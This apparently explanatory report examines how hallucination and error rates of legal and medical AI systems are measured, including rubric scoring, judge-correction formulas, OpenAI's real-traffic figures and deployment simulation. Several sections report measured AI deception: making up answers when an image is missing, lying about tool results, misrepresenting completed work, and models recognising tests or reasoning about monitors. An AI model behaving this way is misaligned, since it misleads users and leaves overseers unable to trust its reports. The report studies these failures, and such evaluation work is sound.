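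On all three tests, the most common result was that the planted error did not lower the score, and sometimes the answer with the error scored higher. Farrow and colleagues summarised the results with paired AUROC, the share of pairs in which the original answer scored higher, counting each tie as half. A value of 1 means that the original always scored higher, and 0.5 means that the rubric did not distinguish between the versions. HealthBench had the best result, 0.599, so the original scored higher only about 20 percentage points more often than it scored lower. HealthBench Professional was close to 0.5. In one of the paper's examples, a dose one hundred times too high left the score almost unchanged.

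Rubrics detected errors better when they named the specific fact that had been altered. But rubric writers can't list every wrong dose or blood pressure target that a model might invent. HealthBench Professional also averaged only about two criteria per question, compared with 11 for HealthBench. Wrong doses and thresholds were among the errors that rubrics detected least well, even though reviewers strongly agreed that these errors mattered.

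Farrow and colleagues also checked individual claims against web searches, using 380 HealthBench pairs in which both versions had received the same score. This method flagged the planted error in about 78% of the pairs, but it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified the originals, so some of those flags may have been correct. In a separate trial, a judge applying a criterion for fabricated evidence often flagged genuine studies, especially ones published after its training data ended.

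The experiment can't estimate a hallucination rate, because planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, and some of the 13 types, such as leaving out a safety warning, involve no false statement. But the experiment does show that a good rubric score is weak evidence that an answer is free of serious errors. Two assistants could have similar scores even if one got many more doses wrong.

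### Questions chosen because experts agree

Test makers can avoid many disputes by choosing questions with an agreed answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), for instance, includes multiple-choice questions that must each have exactly one correct option and a documented legal basis, such as a particular article or ruling. This makes the marking more reliable, but it probably excludes questions on which Colombian courts disagree, even though people with legal problems ask them.

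Leaving contested questions out of a question set can make the measured error rate too low. These questions may be harder, because a model can find support for either side and then present one side as settled law. But leaving them out can also make the measured rate too high, because a contested question has several defensible answers and markers may accept most of them.

Suppose 20% of a firm's questions are contested and an assistant errs on 10% of the others. A test with only settled questions would give an error rate of 10%. If the assistant errs on 30% of the contested questions, the real rate is 14%. If it errs on only 2% of them, the real rate is 8.4%.

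Two law firms could judge the same answer differently. One might treat a flat "yes" to a contested question as an error because it hides the disagreement, while the other might accept any position that a competent lawyer could defend. A test without contested questions can't show whether a model recognises real disagreement. A model that always said the courts were divided would do badly on such a test, but it would sometimes be right in practice.

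### How one judge distorts two rates

Marking errors also affect comparisons between a test and real use, even if the same judge marks both. Suppose an LLM judge catches 85% of bad answers and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. An assistant makes errors in 30% of its answers on a difficult synthetic set but in only 5% of its answers to real queries:

| Share of all answers | Synthetic set | Real queries |
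|---|---|---|
| Truly bad | 30% | 5% |
| Bad and flagged | 25.5% | 4.25% |
| Good but flagged | 3.5% | 4.75% |
| Recorded error rate | 29% | 9% |

The true rates differ sixfold, but the recorded rates differ only about threefold. The recorded rate for synthetic questions is almost right, while the one for real queries is nearly double the true rate. With this judge, the recorded rate is too high whenever the true rate is below 25% and too low whenever it is above 25%.

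Epidemiologists have long had the same problem when estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply their standard correction to LLM judges. For error rates, it is

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

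Sensitivity, the share of bad answers that the judge flags, is 0.85 here. Specificity, the share of good answers that it does not flag, is 0.95. The formula gives (0.29 − 0.05)/0.80, or 30%, for the synthetic set and (0.09 − 0.05)/0.80, or 5%, for real queries.

To use the formula, a tester needs a sample of answers that both the judge and human experts have marked. Lee and colleagues assume that the experts either agree or have a rule for settling disagreements. The corrected rate therefore estimates the rate those experts would have recorded, and it reflects any mistakes they share.

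The comparison also assumes that the judge is equally accurate on both sets of questions. Suppose a tester finds that the judge wrongly flags 5% of good answers on the synthetic set, but it wrongly flags 8% of good answers to real queries. The formula would then give an estimate of 8.6% when the true rate is 5%. If the judge flagged only 2% of good answers to real queries, the estimate would be 1.4%.

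Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that a judge's accuracy can vary much more than this. Fiedler measured it as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is the bottom line of the formula. A perfect judge scores 1, a useless one scores 0, and the judge in the example scores 0.80. Two judges marked answers by two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to exam questions in mathematics and biology:

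| Judge | Subject | Marking Gemma 3 | Marking Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | Mathematics | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mistral Large | Biology | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Mathematics | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Biology | 0.18 | 0.53 |

Dividing by 0.09 multiplies any error in the numerator by about 11. In biology, correcting both models' scores with one estimate of the judge's accuracy could even lead to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. The exact figures may not apply to stronger models or to legal and medical answers, but they are a good reason to measure the judge's accuracy separately for each system and each kind of question.

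Judges probably assess answers to synthetic and real questions differently. A synthetic question often comes with a reference answer, which the judge can compare with the model's reply. A real query usually has no reference answer and may lack important facts, so the judge relies more on its own knowledge. Farrow and colleagues found that the choice of judge mattered more when the marking criteria were general than when they named specific facts.

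A small sample of expert marks adds uncertainty. If a judge wrongly flags five of 100 good answers, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. With an observed error rate of 9%, the corrected rate could then be anywhere from zero to about 8%.

The formula doesn't help if the judge can't detect the errors that occur. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which covers AI agents that carry out transactions for customers, describes a judge that caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns and reported no failures in one batch. Scaling up a count of zero still gives zero, so a company would need people to check a sample of the conversations.

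### Ways to handle contested answers

A tester could score only the facts that anyone can check, such as whether a cited case exists or a dose matches a named edition of a guideline. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) partly does this by linking every medical criterion to a passage in a particular version of a source. Its automatic grader agreed closely with the majority of three physicians, scoring 0.93 where 1 is perfect. Agreement was lower on whether a model had applied the evidence properly to a patient.

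The ten models in that study scored between 0.975 and 0.997 on recall of guidelines, but only between 0.182 and 0.447 on scenarios drawn from real laboratory cases. The models also ranked differently depending on the type of question. These scores aren't hallucination rates, but they show how a test limited to easily checked facts could miss most of the difficulty and make very different systems look almost identical.

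Splitting an answer into small points can make more of it checkable. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025), by the legal software company Robin AI and Amazon Web Services, reports that this helped human markers agree on legal answers. The drawback is that a point can be accurate on its own but misleading because the answer leaves out an exception.

Testers can keep contested answers in the test by reporting a range of error rates. Suppose two lawyers mark 100 answers, both reject 12 of them, and only one lawyer rejects another 15. The tester could report an error rate of 12% to 27%. This is more honest than choosing one figure, but a range this wide is hard to plan with. A hospital deciding how many pharmacists should check answers would have to allow for more than twice as many errors at the top of the range as at the bottom.

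Ranges can also make a clear ranking look uncertain. Suppose one assistant's error rate is 10% under the lenient rule and 20% under the strict rule, while another's is 15% and 25%. The ranges overlap, but the second assistant is worse under both rules, so a buyer should compare the two under the same rule.

A third option is to record how many experts hold each view. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) objects that a majority vote suppresses disagreement, so 94% accuracy against such labels doesn't mean a system is right about 94% of patients. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) recommends letting markers select every label they consider reasonable rather than only one. In an experiment on toxic online comments, the LLM judge that seemed best under the usual method performed 34% worse than the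 one chosen by a method that allowed for more than one reasonable label. Toxicity is probably more subjective than most legal and medical questions, so the gain in those fields could be smaller.

Keeping the disagreement also helps with ranking. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, used 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled. When all five agreed, three other radiologists matched their label about 95% of the time. When the five split three to two, the match rate fell to 63%, not far above a coin toss. At spotting medical devices, the radiologists scored more than 22 points higher than GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 on the unanimous images, but slightly lower than the models on the most divided ones. An average over all the images would partly hide the models' weakness on the unanimous ones, so Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting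 results separately by level of agreement.

This approach requires a lot of expert time. About 94% of the HealthBench cases that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed had only two markers, which is too few to tell a close call from a lone dissent. If 80% of doctors would accept a reply, two randomly chosen doctors would still disagree about it 32% of the time. A third doctor can settle each dispute, but Elangovan and colleagues treat that decision as just another opinion, because a different doctor might have decided the other way. A hospital that wants a single error rate must also choose how many objections make an answer wrong. If 4% of the answers are rejected by all ten of its pharmacists and 15% by at least one, either figure could be the assistant's error rate.

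## What do records of real use show?

Pharmacists need answers from real use to judge, whether a hospital counts every objection or only the unanimous ones. The companies that run chatbots have many such answers, and OpenAI has published several sets of figures based on ChatGPT conversations. Court decisions are another source because they record some of the AI errors that lawyers failed to catch.

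### Factual errors in ChatGPT conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI tested four models on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing turned on. Its factuality grader looked for major and minor errors in the answers. The first three rows below give OpenAI's results, and the last gives the same models' error rates on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions described earlier:

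| | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | gpt-5-main | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT prompts: answers with a major error | 4.8% | 22.0% | 11.6% | 20.6% |
| ChatGPT prompts: claims with any error | 4.5% | 12.7% | 9.6% | 12.9% |
| ChatGPT prompts: correct claims per answer | 7.2 | 7.7 | 5.9 | 6.8 |
| SimpleQA: wrong answers | 40% | 46% | 47% | 52% |

These models are now outdated, but the comparison is still useful because they answered both realistic prompts and questions written for a test. On every error measure, gpt-5-thinking did best, but the order of the other models varied. On SimpleQA, o3 had the second-lowest error rate, but on the ChatGPT prompts it had the largest share of answers with a major error. Two of the six pairs of models switch order between those two measures, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.33. One of those pairs is only one percentage point apart on SimpleQA, so chance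 could explain that switch.

The synthetic tests also gave different estimates of how much gpt-5-thinking improved on o3. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking gave 13% fewer wrong answers. On the ChatGPT prompts, its claim-level error rate was 65% lower, and 78% fewer of its answers had a major error. OpenAI also ran two tests that call for long answers. A language model wrote the questions for LongFact, and FActScore asks for biographies of notable people. On these, gpt-5-thinking made more than 80% fewer factual errors than o3. SimpleQA therefore understated the reduction in claim-level errors, and the long-answer tests overstated it. Browsing can't explain why the synthetic results differed, because the long-answer result held with browsing on or off.

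The 4.8% figure leaves out minor errors. With 7.2 correct claims per answer and 4.5% of claims wrong, gpt-5-thinking made roughly one wrong claim for every three answers. At most about a third of its answers therefore contained an error, and fewer did if some answers had several. Magesh and colleagues counted even immaterial falsehoods, so comparing 4.8% with their 17% for Lexis+ AI doesn't show that ChatGPT was safer.

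### A figure for law but not for medicine

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) reports hallucination rates for GPT-5.2 in five areas, including legal and regulatory questions and financial and tax questions, but not medicine. OpenAI used a model to pick representative prompts in each area. With browsing on, GPT-5.2 Thinking had a hallucination rate below 1% in all five.

The legal figure is much lower than any error rate in the tests of legal AI, but it is probably a share of claims rather than of answers, since OpenAI used "hallucination rate" that way in August. If 1% of claims were wrong, independently of one another, about 7% of answers with seven or eight claims would contain at least one error. The questions probably differ too. ChatGPT's users may ask about deposits and parking fines more often than about disagreements between federal appeals courts. The grader could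 also have missed the kind of errors that Magesh and colleagues found by reading the cited judgments.

The website Aigazine reported figures from the charts for all topics combined. It listed GPT-5.2 Thinking at 0.8% of claims and 5.8% of answers with a major error, which supports reading "below 1%" as a share of claims. It listed GPT-5 Thinking at 1.1% and 7.3%, whereas OpenAI had reported 4.5% and 4.8% for that model in August.

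If Aigazine's figures are right, the same model's claim-level rate fell by three-quarters in four months while its answer-level rate rose by half. A change in the model alone is unlikely to explain both shifts. OpenAI may have used different prompts, a different browsing setting or a grader that split answers into claims differently. So a rate based on real traffic can depend on the test setup almost as much as a synthetic rate does. Buyers should compare models only within the same set of results.

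### When a test and real traffic move in opposite directions

OpenAI also measured deception in December 2025, both in real traffic and in tests designed to provoke it. Deception here includes inventing facts or citations, but also misreporting what a tool returned and sounding more confident than the model's own reasoning justified. The real-traffic figures come from answers to users in a trial before the full release, which monitoring software checked by reading the models' reasoning:

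| | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Prompts like those that had caused deception before | 11.8% | 5.4% |
| Missing image, strict answer format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing image, flexible answer format | 34.1% | 54.0% |
| Broken browsing tool | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Impossible coding tasks | 17.6% | 25.6% |

Deception fell by almost 80% in real traffic but rose on three of the four constructed tests. Someone who saw only those tests would have expected the new model to deceive users more often. On the prompts that resembled past failures, deception did at least fall.

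Both sets of results can be correct. In the missing-image tests, OpenAI removed the charts from a set of questions about charts and checked whether the model answered anyway. Some prompts required a strict format, such as a single integer, and GPT-5.2 tended to answer in that format instead of pointing out that it had no image. Few ChatGPT users would create that situation by accident, but a clinic might if its software sends scanned blood tests to a model and accepts only a number in return. If an upload failed, the model could make up a result. The 88.8% figure would be a more useful warning for that clinic than the 1.6% figure.

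Test results are sometimes close to those from real use. In August, OpenAI tested for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, using a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic. gpt-5-main scored 64% lower than GPT-4o on this test. In early trials with real users, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. These results agree closely, but they cover only one pair of models and measure sycophancy rather than hallucination.

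### Conversations that users flagged

For its two main releases in July and September 2026, OpenAI reported hallucinations on a different set of real conversations, which users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors. It checked whether each new model made any factual error and whether it repeated the flagged one. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the flagged ones significantly less often, but OpenAI cautioned that the conversations were not representative of overall traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a larger improvement over Sol. It also gives a stronger caution that OpenAI expects error rates on these conversations to be much higher than in ordinary use, and that readers should not treat them as rates for ordinary use.

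Flagged conversations are good for checking whether a developer has fixed known mistakes. One weakness of using them to measure hallucination in law or medicine is that users can flag only what they notice. A patient may spot the wrong name for a drug they already take, but not an invented interaction between two drugs, and a tenant is unlikely to read the judgment that a chatbot cites. A test built from flagged conversations will therefore contain few of the errors that are hardest for users to detect.

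The second weakness is that the test can bias comparisons between models. Suppose two models are equally reliable overall but have different gaps in their knowledge. If most of the flags came from users of the older model, the test would contain many questions about that model's gaps and few about the newer one's, so the newer model would wrongly appear more reliable. OpenAI could reduce this bias by collecting flags on both models and reporting the results separately.

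OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant, which became ChatGPT's default model, made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in areas such as medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer on flagged conversations. These figures can help someone decide whether to upgrade, but not how many answers to check, because a 52.5% reduction could be from 20 wrong claims in 100 to about 10, or from two in 1,000 to about one. The difference between the two reductions also shows that the size of an improvement depends on the prompts used.

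### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A hospital would like to know a new model's error rate before its staff start using it. In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested OpenAI's way of forecasting such rates. The method has four steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
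2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Have a grading model label the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and search them for new kinds. The share of replies with each label is the forecast.
4. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026, and graded them for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hate speech to misreporting what a tool had returned. They excluded enterprise accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to improve its models with their data. The sample therefore lacks much of the professional use in law firms and hospitals, and all conversations with uploaded documents such as leases and blood test results.

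Simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Across three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content, such as hate speech or sexual material, rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation got the direction right for 12 of them (92%). OpenAI's usual set of deliberately hard prompts got seven right (54%). Three of its six misses were ties on extremist content, where no model failed on any of the hard prompts, so the results could not show whether the rate had risen or fallen. Without those ties, it got seven out of ten.

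This comparison is only indirect evidence about synthetic questions in law and medicine. Its hard prompts came from real users and were chosen because earlier models had misbehaved on them, and it did not cover factual errors. It does suggest that choosing questions for their difficulty, as makers of legal and medical tests often do, can make a forecast inaccurate even when real users wrote every question.

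Forecasting the rates themselves was harder. In the main test, on GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues fixed their final forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the results. They compared simulation with simply assuming that each rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. Simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but no better on average (p = 0.66). It was closer for eight of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine that changed less.

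### The forecast for fabricated facts

One of the 20 categories is "fabricated facts". The table shows it alongside four others, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
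| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Simulation predicted that fabricated facts would fall by more than half, but they rose by 20%, so a forecast of no change would have been much closer. Simulation did correctly predict that lying about tools would triple.

These two categories largely determine the overall result. On the measure that Williams and colleagues used, fabricated facts hurt simulation's average more than any other category, and without them simulation would have beaten the forecast of no change on average. Simulation had its biggest success with lying about tools, and its average would have been much worse without that category. The average over all 20 categories is therefore weak evidence of how the method would do on a new one.

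The researchers first entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. This made the forecast of no change look much worse than it was, and simulation look better by comparison. They found and corrected the error after seeing the results.

The category is also much narrower than hallucination. The grader reads the model's reasoning and counts a reply only if it presents something as true that the reasoning has already indicated is false. A reply that cites a nonexistent judgment doesn't count if nothing in the reasoning indicates that the judgment is fake. This probably explains why the rate for GPT-5.2 is under 0.3% of replies, while Aigazine's figure for answers with a major factual error is 5.8%. Simulation could be better or worse at forecasting errors that the reasoning doesn't flag, which are likely to be the larger problem in law and medicine.

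OpenAI used simulation again in July 2026, for GPT-5.6 Sol. The forecasts apparently included a rise in fabricated facts. OpenAI did not consider this particularly risky, because the rate was very low and its grader for that category was less precise than others. It could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the method too much.

### Real questions under the wrong conditions

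The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. Simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 21 times as high. To find out why forecasts failed, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. If $F$ is the forecast, $M$ is the rate in those rewritten replies and $A$ is the actual rate, then

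$$\frac{F}{A} = \frac{F}{M} \times \frac{M}{A}$$

The first factor on the right measures the effect of using old conversations, since GPT-5.2's users may have asked for different things. The second measures the effect of replaying a conversation instead of having it live. In both $M$ and $A$, the same model replies to the same kinds of message, so any large difference must come from the software around the model, such as the search tool.

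Replay conditions caused more of the largest errors than the mix of prompts did. With a perfect replay, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. OpenAI suspects the main problem was that the software generating the replies differed from the version its users had, and it has since fixed this.

The weights $w_t$ were roughly right, but the measured error rates $d_t$ did not match the real ones, $e_t$. The same problem can arise when testing a legal or medical product on questions from its logs. A RAG system's answer depends on what its search returns at the time, so replaying last year's questions against a newer collection of judgments can give the wrong rate even though the questions are real. Changing the instructions to the model can do the same.

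Live searches are hard to reproduce. For OpenAI's coding agents, Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the results each tool would have returned. At first, a detector that saw a real and a simulated session side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, after the researchers gave the simulating model aids such as the original session, a copy of the code and past tool results. A legal publisher could try something similar with saved search results, but the simulated judgments would have to be accurate as well as convincing.

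Real rates also change while the model stays the same. In OpenAI's weekly figures, rates typically varied more while one model was in use than they changed from one model to the next. Some of this variation may reflect changes to the instructions OpenAI gave its models. A hospital that measures an assistant's error rate in March should therefore expect a different rate in June, and a synthetic test that matched the March rate might not match the June one.

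### A public substitute for private logs

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection used in several of the studies of real queries. Williams and colleagues ran the same simulation on 100,000 WildChat conversations. The estimated rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. This was better than they had reason to expect, since the WildChat conversations took place in 2023 and 2024 with much older models.

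Some estimates missed by much more than the average. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. With that margin, an estimate of 0.3% could mean a real rate anywhere from about 0.03% to 3.3%. Such estimates might help a regulator tell common failures from very rare ones, but they are too imprecise for a hospital to use in planning staffing.

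Estimates were much worse for six categories, including fabricated facts, that Sheahan and Carroll associate with more complex, tool-based tasks. The grader for fabricated facts also relies on the model's reasoning, which outside researchers usually can't see. Hiding the reasoning raised the average error across the misalignment categories only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but it roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

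WildChat is only moderately useful for ranking models. Williams and colleagues used it to predict which of two OpenAI models would have the lower rate of a given failure, and they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For each kind of failure, Sheahan and Carroll ranked the five models by their WildChat rates and by their real rates. The average rank correlation was 0.57.

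Rankings from WildChat agreed far more closely with those from a synthetic test called Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates conversations designed to bring out serious misbehaviour such as deception. Sheahan and Carroll had models from four companies reply to 10,000 WildChat prompts and had GPT-5.4 Thinking judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. For the 11 models that also had published Petri scores, the rank correlation was 0.97, and 53 of the 55 pairs of models were in the same order in both rankings.

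This is the strongest agreement between a synthetic test and real users' prompts in any of the comparisons so far, but it is weak evidence about hallucination. WildChat prompts are not the current traffic of any of these models. The judge came from one of the four companies and had no fixed definition of misalignment. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both tests may mostly reflect common failures, such as weak handling of uncertainty, or a general level of quality. If general quality explains the match, the Petri and WildChat results would be similar on which models are good overall but would not show which of two good models invents fewer court cases.

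### Can models tell that they are being tested?

Another possible flaw in synthetic tests is that a model may recognise them and behave differently. Williams and colleagues collected GPT-5.2 sessions from real use, simulation and several traditional tests, then asked a separate copy of the model whether each one was real or a test. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the sessions in each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real sessions and 5.1% of simulated ones. Its judgments seemed to be based on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style wording. Many of the real sessions it mistook for tests came from students with homework or users trying out the model's abilities.

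A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while it answers. The researchers also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for signs that it was considering how someone would grade or monitor it. They found such signs in 62% of sessions in tests for scheming, which can involve deceiving overseers, but in only 1.5% for a mathematics exam and 0.8% for a set of research questions. On a scale from 0 to 100, these thoughts had an average influence of 50.5 on the model's decisions in the scheming tests, but less than 1 in the other two.

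Legal and medical question sets are more like the exam than the scheming tests, so these results give little reason to think that recognition distorts the hallucination rates measured with them. But Williams and colleagues did not measure whether recognition changes how often a model states something false. Their method also detects recognition only when a model puts it into words. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it, so the same method could miss more cases in newer models.

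Signs that an answer will be graded could raise or lower a model's hallucination rate. The model might guess where it would otherwise have answered "I don't know", because most exams reward guessing, or it might check its answer more carefully than it would for an ordinary user. A tester could find out by asking the same medical questions with and without a sentence stating that someone will grade the answer. Moving each question from an exam into a chat would be a weaker experiment, since that also changes the wording and the amount of detail.

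### Errors that reach a court

Legal errors sometimes leave a public record. When a lawyer files a document that cites a nonexistent case, the other side or the judge may look up the case, and the court may then mention the problem in a decision. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database that now lists more than 2,000 decisions about AI-invented material.

These decisions are excellent evidence that invented citations get past lawyers and into court. They can't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. If $N$ is that number, $f$ is the share that contain invented material and $d$ is the share of those that someone catches and the database records, then the number of decisions is roughly

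$$C = N \times f \times d$$

The database gives only $C$, and very different situations could produce the same count:

| Filings prepared with AI | Share with invented material | Share caught and recorded | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 2% | 50% | 2,000 |
| 2,000,000 | 1% | 10% | 2,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.1% | 20% | 2,000 |

The share of faulty filings differs 20-fold between the first row and the last. A rising count is just as hard to interpret, because it could mean that models have become less reliable, that more lawyers are using AI, or that more judges are checking citations. The database can't be used to rank products either. If one chatbot appeared in most of the decisions, it might just be the most widely used.

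Researchers can get closer to a rate by checking every citation in a random sample of filings, which gives them a denominator. If ten of 1,000 filings cited a case that doesn't exist, the true share would probably be between 0.5% and 1.8%. Some of those citations would be ordinary human mistakes, such as a wrong page number, so researchers should check filings from before chatbots became available in the same way and compare the results.

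Even a perfect citation check would measure the combined performance of the model and the lawyer. If an assistant puts an invented case in 5% of its drafts and lawyers remove nine out of ten, only 0.5% of the filings will contain one. Looking up a citation also shows only that the case exists. Westlaw's answer about returned collateral would pass this check, even though it cited a real judgment for the opposite of what the court had held.

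Wrong medical answers are less likely than wrong legal ones to leave a public record, because a private conversation about symptoms has no opposing party with a reason to check them. A hospital can count its assistant's answers as well as the errors that staff report, but the reports alone can understate the error rate. Suppose staff report 30 errors in a month in which the assistant gives 10,000 answers, a rate of 0.3%. If pharmacists then check a random 500 of those answers and find 20 wrong, the rate is about 4%, and staff have reported only about one error in 13.

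## Can a synthetic rate be corrected to fit real use?

A hospital whose pharmacists check a random sample of answers from real use has measured its error rate directly and doesn't need to correct a synthetic one. Buyers, regulators and outside researchers usually have only a score from a synthetic question set and perhaps a rough idea of what people ask. Several statistical methods can adjust that score to fit real use, but each relies on assumptions or on some real queries.

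### Changing the mix of questions

The simplest correction is reweighting. The tester keeps the error rate measured for each type of question and replaces the test's mix with the real one. In the notation used earlier for the real rate, this means calculating $\sum_t w_t \, d_t$ instead of $\sum_t v_t \, d_t$. Here is an invented example for a legal assistant:

| Type of question | Error rate on the test | Share of the test | Share of real use |
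|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 10% | 20% | 45% |
| General research | 20% | 40% | 45% |
| Place or date | 35% | 20% | 7% |
| False premise | 40% | 20% | 3% |
| **Overall error rate** | | **25%** | **17%** |

The test gives a rate of 25%, and reweighting lowers it to about 17%. The reweighted estimate is guaranteed to match the real rate only if every type of question in real use appears in the test and the model hallucinates as often on test questions of each type as on real ones. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026), which proposes a way to calculate "deployment-weighted scores", assumes both conditions.

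Suppose the second condition fails because people leave out facts, which raises every error rate by half. The true rate is then about 26%. The raw score of 25% was close only because, as in the law firm's example, the surplus of hard questions raised it about as much as the overly clear wording lowered it. Reweighting corrected only for the surplus of hard questions, so it made the estimate worse.

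The first condition fails if, for example, the four types make up only 80% of real use and the other 20% is work the test never covered, such as drafting letters. The tested types then contribute about 14 percentage points to the overall rate, and the untested work could add anything from zero to 20, so the reweighted estimate is a range from about 14% to 34%. Assuming that the untested work is no easier than factual recall and no harder than false premises would narrow the range to between 16% and 22%, but nothing in the test supports that assumption.

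Both conditions failed for the student chatbot that Kucia and Gawlik studied. The academic calendar accounted for 7.5% of students' questions, but the generated set had no questions in that category. In most of the largest shared topics, search did worse on students' questions than on generated ones. The exception was class schedules, the most common topic, where students' short questions easily matched the main schedule page. Because the difference varied by topic, multiplying every rate by the same factor to allow for real wording would also have failed. These results concern search, but reweighting a hallucination rate requires the same conditions.

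### Reweighting the tests of legal research tools

Magesh and colleagues published the number of hallucinations for each task, so anyone can reweight their results to fit a different mix of questions. The table below does this for two invented mixes. The routine mix is the one in the example above. The disputed-law mix is 60% questions about place or date, 30% general research, 5% false premises and 5% factual recall.

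| | Published hallucination rate | Routine mix | Disputed-law mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 17% | 12% | 18% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 17% | 14% | 20% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 33% | 26% | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 43% | 48% | 45% |

The rate for Lexis+ AI is 50% higher under the disputed-law mix than under the routine one, and the rate for Westlaw's tool differs by 11 percentage points. The four systems rank in the same order under both mixes. This comparison helps show how much the published rates depend on the choice of questions, but it doesn't show what rate any law firm would see, because both mixes are invented and the researchers deliberately wrote hard questions.

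Hallucination rates also vary widely within categories. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on none of the 20 general research questions about well-established legal rules, but on eight of the 20 about how one Supreme Court case had treated another. A firm that never asks about the treatment of cases should leave those 20 questions out, which lowers the tool's estimate under the routine mix from 12% to about 9%. The same change raises the estimate for Westlaw's tool from 26% to about 28%, because it did worse on the settled rules than on the treatment of cases.

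Narrower question types would make the second condition more plausible, since the questions within each type would be more alike, but they would leave fewer questions per type. A tool that makes no errors on 20 questions could still have a true error rate of up to about 17%. Magesh and colleagues warn that their narrowest groups are too small for meaningful standard errors.

### Weighting individual questions

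Importance weighting applies the same idea to each question. The weight of a test question is the frequency of questions like it in real use, divided by their frequency in the test. In the invented example, a factual recall question has a weight of 45/20, or 2.25, and a false-premise question has a weight of 3/20, or 0.15. The tester then takes a weighted average of the errors.

With fixed types like these, the result is the same as reweighting. The advantage is that a tester can compare questions by topic, length and wording at once, so that a vague question about eviction counts for more than a detailed one. To do this, a tester can train a classifier to tell real queries from test questions and convert its probabilities into weights. Similarly, for programming, *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) fits statistical models to two sets of questions and uses the weights to predict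 a language model's score on one set from its results on the other, without running any of the new code.

Reweighting test questions to match real use is sound in principle, because the expected score depends only on the prompts if the model and the scoring stay the same. But weights can't supply questions that the test lacks, and when it has only a few of a common kind, those few can dominate the estimate. Suppose half of real queries are short, vague messages, but only five of 500 test questions resemble them. Each of those five gets a weight of 50, so a single wrong answer among them adds ten percentage points to the estimate.

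Even moderate weights reduce precision. A rough measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i g_i\right)^2}{\sum_i g_i^2}$$

where $g_i$ is the weight of question $i$. With the weights in the invented example, 1,000 test questions are worth only about 650 questions drawn in the real proportions.

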